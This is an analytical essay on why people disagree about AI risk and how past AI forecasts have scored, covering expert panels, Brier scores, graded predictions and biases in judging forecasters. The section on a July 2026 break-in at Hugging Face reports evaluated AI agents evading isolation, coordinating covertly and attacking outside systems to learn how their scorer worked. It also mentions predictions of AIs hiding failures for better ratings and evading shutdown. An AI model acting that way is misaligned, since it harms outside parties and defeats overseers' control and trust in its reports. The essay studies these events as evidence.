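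The two sides also described different workplaces. Company researchers said that they regularly discuss recursive improvement at work and that their leaders encourage it. One academic said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. If he is right, university researchers had mostly not examined the forecast of an intelligence explosion, rather than examined and rejected it.

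Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Interviewees at the laboratories added that academics who already believe strongly in the technology tend to take jobs there, so opinion in laboratories and universities could differ without anyone changing their mind.

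Field and colleagues' interviews are most useful as an account of how two groups with the same training can come to weigh the same evidence differently. The researchers don't claim to have measured expert opinion as a whole. They found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and personal networks, one author did most of the interpretation, and they used a language model to sort the interviewees' positions for their charts. The interviews are also a year old.

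### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where people disagree about AI risk without bringing them together. They used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined their results. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

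On existential risk they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for root divergences, meaning disagreements that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other one. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the roots would follow the mix of premises in the arguments. They didn't:

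| Kind of premise | Share expected | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the remainder, about 4%. One example compares Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, and whether people will find countermeasures, as they have for past technologies, when there is no second chance.

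The podcast's host chose the guests. They usually talked to him and not to each other, so some of the contradictions might have disappeared in a direct conversation. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

Koçak and colleagues say that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, that people differ over causes and forecasts more than over morals. The two results are consistent, but the labels don't cover the institute's finding that people disagree about how much weight a long theoretical argument deserves. Two speakers who differed only about that would probably be labeled as disagreeing about several causal premises. Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that research can narrow causal disagreements and that evidence can settle forecasts. The cruxes of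 2023 suggest that this will be slow, at least before 2030.

### The institute's 2026 panel

The institute now puts questions repeatedly to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel forecast a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians, which stand here beside those from 2022:

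| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' median for 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. Months of argument had failed to bring the two groups closer, and the later narrowing may reflect a change in who answered, since nearly all of it comes from the lower figures of a new expert panel the institute had assembled. More strikingly, the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although only four years remained, compared with eight in 2022.

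The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports the panel's forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected earlier, smaller disasters to force governments into protective measures.

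The panel disagreed much less about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. Superforecasters were more worried than experts here, with a median of 70%. The public's median was 35%.

The survey closed about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2023 the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The institute has not yet published catastrophe forecasts made after the break-in.

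## How past forecasts scored once the outcome was known

Some of the forecasts that experts disagreed about can now be scored. Nearly all of these are about AI capabilities, such as whether a system would reach gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest by 2025. The results are good evidence of who understood the pace of AI progress, but weak evidence of who is right about harm, because few people predicted a catastrophe by a near date.

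### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides whether the event happened, and that can be disputed. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16%. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. Some readers doubted at first that the result met the terms, but an online prediction market on the question eventually resolved to "yes", and one reader reports that Christiano confirmed it.

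The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who is always certain and always wrong.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
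|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky scored 0.14 better than Christiano, but both scored far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Yudkowsky had thought it about five times as likely that no AI would win gold as that one would. If none had won, Christiano would have scored better by only 0.02.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 16% and states a probability *p* expects a score of 0.16 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.84 × *p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* is 16%.

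The instructions to language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describe two skills that lower a Brier score. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The other is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

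Critics called the record of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores public forecasts, "near chance" on yes-or-no questions about AI. Its staff replied that a Brier score of 0.207 is not comparable to a coin flip, which would indeed earn a worse score of 0.25. But if about 29% of the questions resolved to "yes", anyone could have scored 0.207 by answering 29% every time, so a Brier score means little unless one knows how often the events happened.

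### Two panels, 32 milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 against events up to 2023. In both surveys, Katja Grace's team asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel.

| Milestone | Reached | 2016 median | 2022 median |
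|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

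Alexander judged the 2016 panel "just right". It predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside its 90% range. The 2022 panel did badly. AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all before the panel's median date and eight before its 90% range began.

Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the 2022 panel answered, so its members may have suspected a trick or assumed they had misread the question. Alexander therefore looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. The order in which the panel expected AI to manage tasks also barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which it did.

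He doubts that the researchers of 2016 were wiser than those of 2022. He suspects that people with no worked-out view choose a distance from the present that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something hard but possible. If so, researchers who gave six years in 2016 would look prescient in 2022, while those who gave the same answer in 2022 would look foolish. The median milestone moved three years between the two surveys. It would not have moved if the panels had held to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had held to a fixed distance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks compared, despite seven years of progress.

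Alexander's verdict on the 2016 panel is a little generous. He counts making a three-dimensional model from video and transcribing speech as achieved when he grades that panel, but not when he grades the 2022 panel. Without them, the number of milestones that AI reached ahead of the 2016 dates falls from six to four.

Grading in 2023 also left out forecasts that had not yet resolved but now look decades too late. The 2016 panel's median date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051, and its median for proving publishable theorems was 2066. An IMO gold medal doesn't settle either question, but it suggests both dates are much too late. The 2022 panel moved them to 2027 and 2037, so its mathematics forecasts were probably better.

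### People with forecasting records

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, so a lack of forecasting expertise may not fully explain why the researchers failed. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on two hard benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The MATH results fell in the far upper tail of their predictions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters working through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

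*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the opposite ranking, with experts underestimating progress even more than forecasters. The two comparisons may cover different experts, since this review also draws on the 2022 AI Impacts panel. In both accounts, experts and forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts argued for four months in 2022, is a better test because the two groups answered the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. Four were about AI progress:

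| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event that someone thought 2.3% likely is a much more serious surprise than one they thought 25% likely. On the IMO question alone, the superforecasters' figure gives a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84. Still, the four results are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones, since the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them.

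Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. Companies captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", but taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

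In 2022, Christiano wrote down how his views would change if an AI won a gold medal. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden, very fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would also grant Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which means doubling the weight of Yudkowsky's opinion relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given twice the probability to that outcome. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained an eighth of a bit. He softened the rule because neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about their deeper disagreements, and that they had failed to find any other disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world.

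### Long predictions, graded line by line

Some authors have described whole future years, which gives readers dozens of claims to check. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues divided those predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them in random order, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments and found 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false. They couldn't classify the other 11%. A separate group, who did not grade at random, found more errors.

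Kurzweil got 42% of the predictions right, counting both "true" and "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues call this impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific and some failed for that reason. They were less impressed by his own reviews, which gave him 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. They conclude that his method of extending exponential trends in computing deserves more trust than his judgement.

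In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions for the first three years and grades 19 as right, 9 as partly right and 7 as wrong. (Its summary gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share graded fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and revised some scores after consulting Eli Lifland, a co-author of Kokotajlo's later *AI 2027*.

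The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018, and its writers grade them the following year.

| Forecasts | Graded by | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 27% | 29% | 32% |
| Kokotajlo, for 2022–24 | One reader | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| State of AI Report, 2018–25 | Its own writers | 48% | 19% | 33% |

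The rows aren't a ranking of the forecasters, because Kurzweil was predicting ten years ahead and the State of AI Report only one. Some graders were also stricter than others, and a prediction such as "the hype is building", which counted in Kokotajlo's favor, is easier to meet than a predicted benchmark score.

The most impressive part of Kokotajlo's essay is the sequence of technical steps. He expected developers to move from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, then to groups of models that check one another's work. He told Collier (2026), who interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be and had been somewhat lucky with the years. He wrongly expected companies to create agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, and he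 wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of users by 2026 when there are billions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" but lists exceptions, including American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in 2022. Alexander, who runs that blog, helped to write *AI 2027* and had a reason to admire Kokotajlo, its lead author.

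*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for that year in February 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace but which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do.

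One of the lowest grades was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said the authors had set the starting point too high because they wrote before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was running ahead of the scenario, according to a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

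They judged most of their qualitative descriptions of 2025 to be accurate, including that AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that coding agents began to change programming. They conceded that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, rather than three to nine months apart as they had written. At 65% of the predicted pace, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence that they had placed in 2027 would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. It is too early to score that part of the forecast or the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone.

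Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind the most advanced ones.

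### Misses on each side

People who worry about AI have made some clear errors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists well after five years. Hinton was forecasting what software could do with an image, and a radiologist's job includes much more than that. Surveyed researchers had the opposite trouble relating tasks to jobs when they predicted that every occupation would be automated decades after every task.

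Many people also feared that AI-generated disinformation would swamp the 2024 elections. Kokotajlo's essay described political campaigns relying heavily on AI persuasion before an election that he imagined Kamala Harris winning. He thought American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", and she pointed out that even people fairly sceptical of AI had shared the fear. Neither is sure how large the effect has been, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Kokotajlo thinks it could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anyone noticing.

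Predictions that progress was about to stall have done badly too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Many people concluded that real progress would take years, but OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% by the end of 2024. The superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance of an IMO gold medal made the same kind of error, judging reasonably from slow progress just before it sped up.

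The sides overlap more than their labels suggest. Kokotajlo, among the best-known people warning of catastrophe, also wrote that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as expectations went unmet and the growth of chatbots slowed. Christiano, who now warns of losing control in the near term, gave the IMO gold only half of Yudkowsky's probability. Some optimists about capability were also wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 37%. Kokotajlo says that Dario Amodei also expected artificial general intelligence to have arrived by now.

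### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI-safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. The charge is literally true only if advocates said AI would cause a catastrophe by a date that has now passed.

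The best-known warnings can't be scored yet. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and the 22-word statement on extinction give no date by which disaster would strike. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects the end. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people in five to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043. Jacob Coxon's "end of the decade", Amodei's botnet and the deadly ending of *AI 2027* are all still in the future.

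There are small exceptions. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that the first serious AI incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would come in 2025, and marks it "likely false". Critics often mention GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release in full. The company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction, so that episode belongs with the fears about elections.

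Some proposals for regulation come closer to a false alarm. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had probably passed that threshold already with a Llama 2 model that anyone could download, and people have used it since without catastrophe. The proposal was a precaution rather than a forecast of disaster, and the risk it described depended on misalignment, but a reader could fairly conclude that the threshold was too low.

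The defence doesn't show that the warnings were accurate, because undated warnings can't fail. This applies to Turing as much as to anyone else who never named a year. Critics are mistaken when they say the warnings have been disproved, but supporters are also mistaken when they treat a lack of failed predictions as a sign of accuracy.

Past scares are of limited help in judging AI risk. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and agreed that there was no danger before the machine started. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI. The "millennium bug" was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, partly because programmers had spent more than a decade repairing the fault, and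 many people then took the warning for a panic. Engineers are not known to have repaired any comparable fault in the AI models released so far.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most discussed test of predictions about AI behaviour, as opposed to capability, came between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

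This closely fits Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue a score and work too fast for people to follow. According to OpenAI's own report, the company found only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents had probably carried it out. *AI 2027* also did fairly well. It predicted that training an AI to code and browse the web would make it a good hacker, and that it would sometimes hide its failures to get better ratings.

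Omohundro's argument about the drives of advanced AI gets more limited support. The agents sought access and information that nobody had meant them to have, because it would help with their assigned task. This fits his weak claim that an AI could develop such drives. One incident can't show how often this happens, so it can't establish his strong claim that an AI very probably would. METR's account of the agents' motives also doesn't include self-preservation or a desire for power for its own sake.

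People who expect catastrophe can reasonably point out that hundreds of agents cooperated across barriers meant to separate them and attacked a company unconnected to the test. The agents did this merely to understand a scorer, and a more capable system with a more ambitious goal might do far more damage. A sceptic can answer, much as Samuel answered Wiener, that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and failed to contain them, so their hacking was unsurprising.

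The sceptic's reply explains why the agents hacked, but not why they hacked that target or built a way to communicate. It is a stronger objection to the claim that AI systems want power. On the evidence METR gives, the incident supports forecasts that AI systems will pursue badly specified goals in harmful ways, but gives much weaker support to forecasts that they will try to take control. The incident also falls short of the finding that sceptics and concerned experts identified as the crux in 2023, that AI could copy itself unaided and avoid being shut down.

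### Extinction forecasts are still open

Accuracy on resolved questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament does not show which side is right in the larger argument. The institute ranked participants by accuracy and compared their estimates of existential risk. The correlations between the two were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter did not consistently hold any particular view of the risk by 2100.

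Waiting for extinction forecasts to resolve won't allow a fair comparison either, because people can only score them if humanity survives, and survival favours the lower estimate, whichever was more reasonable. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity dies out, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.998, which favours the higher estimate, but nobody will be alive to calculate them. If humanity survives, the scores are 0.01 and 0.000001, a gap about a fourteenth of the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

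More tournament questions resolve in 2030, and some are better suited to distinguishing the two sides. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Others concern spending on computing research and the share of people in work. Very high estimates of extinction risk can also score badly in the meantime if they specify a date. For example, a 90% forecast of extinction by the end of 2030 would get a Brier score of 0.81 if extinction did not occur.

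## Whether being right later shows that the reasoning was good

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, used to nod along when critics called AI a con. Then he compared what the critics had predicted with what the alarmed had predicted, and changed sides. He explains why in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), an essay from November of that year. His argument has five steps:

1. People who dismiss AI have a terrible record of prediction.
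2. People who fear it have an excellent one, because they looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed that the line would keep going up.
3. When two groups of experts disagree, the group with the better record deserves belief, however strange its claims sound.
4. That group now expects a catastrophe. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI kills most of humanity in 2030, and the world is running five months ahead of the scenario.
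5. The public should therefore panic.

Believing people who have been right before is a sensible rule for anyone who can't judge the arguments directly. How much weight a record deserves depends on whose it is, how many separate successes it contains, and whether those successes were on the same kind of question.

### Bregman's two groups

Bregman looks most closely at the record of one sceptic, Ed Zitron, a commentator on the technology business. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. In 2025, for example, Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. A year later Gemini had 750 million. Zitron's record is a good reason to ignore his views on what AI can do, but it has little bearing on researchers who expected rapid progress and still doubt that it will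 end in disaster. Bregman's division leaves those researchers out.

He chose the other group partly by its results, since "those who called it right a decade ago" have a good record by definition. Ray Kurzweil extended the same exponential lines and looks forward to where they lead, so people alarmed about AI aren't the only ones who use the method. Others were alarmed a decade ago but expected AI to come from a small, clever team rather than from ever more chips.

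The claim about being five months ahead is also less stable than it sounds. In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors put progress at about 65% of the pace they had described. By November, Bregman could cite a later update on their blog to support the opposite conclusion. He also cites an investigation by METR inside Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR's finding is the best evidence in the essay, and its strength doesn't depend on anyone having predicted it.

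### How knowing the result changes the verdict

Two well-known biases affect people who compare old forecasts with what happened. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) demonstrated one of them, hindsight bias. Participants read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some weren't told how the war ended, while the others were told that one of the four endings had happened, with a different ending for each group. Those who weren't told put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, and those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. The effect appeared even when the ending participants were given was false.

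Fischhoff then asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still gave that ending too high a probability, and they overestimated what other people would have foreseen. This tendency to see a result as more predictable than it was is called hindsight bias.

Today's readers of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay can hardly avoid hindsight bias. The step from text predictors to chatbots now looks obvious, so the people who missed it look foolish and Kokotajlo looks less impressive than he was.

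Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated the other bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. Participants who read that the patient survived rated the decision more highly than those who read that he died, although both groups had the same information, including the 8% risk. When asked, participants agreed that the outcome shouldn't count. Nobody had misremembered the odds, so outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias.

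Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the physician knew, so the outcome was irrelevant to whether he had decided well. Readers of an AI forecast usually can't inspect the forecaster's evidence and may not be able to follow the reasoning, so they can learn something from the outcome that they couldn't have learned otherwise.

### Tetlock's case for scoring

Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' predictions because he had seen experts avoid being held to theirs. In the 1980s he sat on a committee of American scholars concerned with preventing nuclear war. Its liberals and conservatives disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond to pressure from President Reagan. Hardly anyone had predicted the reforms that Mikhail Gorbachev began after coming to power, yet both camps readily explained them without changing their theories.

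Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over nearly two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts whom the media often consulted did worse than obscure ones. Experts whose forecasts failed seldom said they had been wrong. They said they had been nearly right, that only the timing was off, or that some unforeseeable shock had intervened.

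Without scores, an audience can judge forecasters by little except how well they argue, and Tetlock's results suggest that this is a poor guide. Outcome bias is a real error, but ignoring outcomes would mean that fluent people with bad theories were never held accountable for them. Scoring many forecasts reduces outcome bias, because luck tends to cancel out over a hundred questions but can't over one.

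Bregman is fair to cite Tetlock against Zitron, but another of Tetlock's findings should make Bregman more cautious. Experts who fitted everything to one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, and "the line keeps going up" is one big idea. That idea has been right for a decade. People who hold such an idea do very well while it works, but they are often among the last to notice when it stops working.

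### What five hits are worth

Probability theory has a rule for how far a success should raise someone's confidence in a method:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the method is reliable before the result is known, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the method is reliable, divided by its probability if the method isn't.

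Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a forecaster's method is reliable. Reliable methods get questions of this kind right 80% of the time and unreliable ones 40%, so each correct forecast doubles the odds that the method is reliable. Five independent correct forecasts multiply the odds by 32, raising them to 8 to 1, so the reader should now be about 89% confident.

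Now suppose that all five hits followed from one trend, such as the steady growth of computing power. If the trend holds, all five predictions come true, however good or bad the forecaster is. The first hit still doubles the odds, but the other four are certain to follow from it and add nothing, so the odds are 1 to 2.

With the same figures, a reliable method misses 20% of the time and an unreliable one 60%, so each independent miss divides the odds that the method is reliable by 3.

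| Evidence | Prior odds multiplied by | Odds that the method is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Five independent hits | 32 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Five hits that rest on one trend | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Five independent hits and two independent misses | 32/9 | 8 to 9 | 47% |

Real records fall somewhere between predictions that are all independent and predictions that all follow from a single trend. Kokotajlo extended a trend, but he also described a sequence of technical steps, and he could have got the trend right and the steps wrong. If his later hits were each 1.2 times as probable under a reliable method as under an unreliable one, five hits would bring the odds to about even. The same discount applies to sceptics. Many of Zitron's 25 misses look like versions of one belief, that AI has peaked and the money will run out, so they count as far fewer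 than 25 separate failures.

The result also depends on how the forecaster was chosen. Odds of 1 to 4 are reasonable for someone the reader picked out beforehand, but not for someone who became famous because the forecasts came true. Suppose 10,000 people publish guesses about technology and only 10 of them have a reliable method. With the same hit rates, about three of the reliable people and about 102 of the others will get five independent questions right. Someone who later looks for people with perfect records will find more than a hundred, about 97% of whom were lucky.

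A forecast can also come true in a way its author didn't foresee. AI agents arrived without the training on games that Kokotajlo expected, so his prediction of them is weaker evidence that he understood how developers would build them.

Doubters can be lucky in the same way. In 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argued that GPT-2, the language model OpenAI was reluctant to release, wasn't dangerous, and it did no great harm. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he now says that he was right only because GPT-2 was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and that the people who worried about what later models could do had the better argument. He thinks being right for the wrong reasons is worse than being wrong for the right ones. He is correct about people who have to make the next forecast, because they will reuse a bad reason that happened to work.

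### From capability to catastrophe

Nearly all the successes that Bregman counts were forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and he grants in his essay that the "crazy people" were right about capabilities. Richard Hanania separates capabilities from economic effects more sharply in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He accepts that people in the industry have been clearly right that AI would get much better very fast, but he finds the absence of disruption more puzzling as a result, and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

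His question has less force against the forecast of catastrophe than against forecasts of an economic boom. *AI 2027* predicts that the largest effects will come after AI systems begin to improve themselves. A fairly ordinary 2026 is therefore nearly as probable under that forecast as under his view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

That later step is a separate premise. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says its biggest disagreement with people who regard AI as a normal technology is over whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within the next 2 to 10 years. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence that such a loop is starting. Forecasting successes from 2021 to 2025 are much weaker evidence for it, because those forecasts required only that the existing trend continue.

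Even the trend is open to argument. A critic told Hanania that several measures of AI capability show exponential growth, and that extending them implies very short timelines. Hanania replies in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* by pointing to an article by the technology writer Ramez Naam on how such graphs can mislead. If the same few graphs support both the past successes and the next forecast, an error in them would weaken both.

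Some people accept nearly everything Bregman says about capability but reject his conclusion. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he likened extinction by AI to aliens landing tomorrow. He called it "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films and science fiction. That might explain why people believe in the risk, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Still, his position is consistent, and no number of correct forecasts about mathematics contests could refute it.

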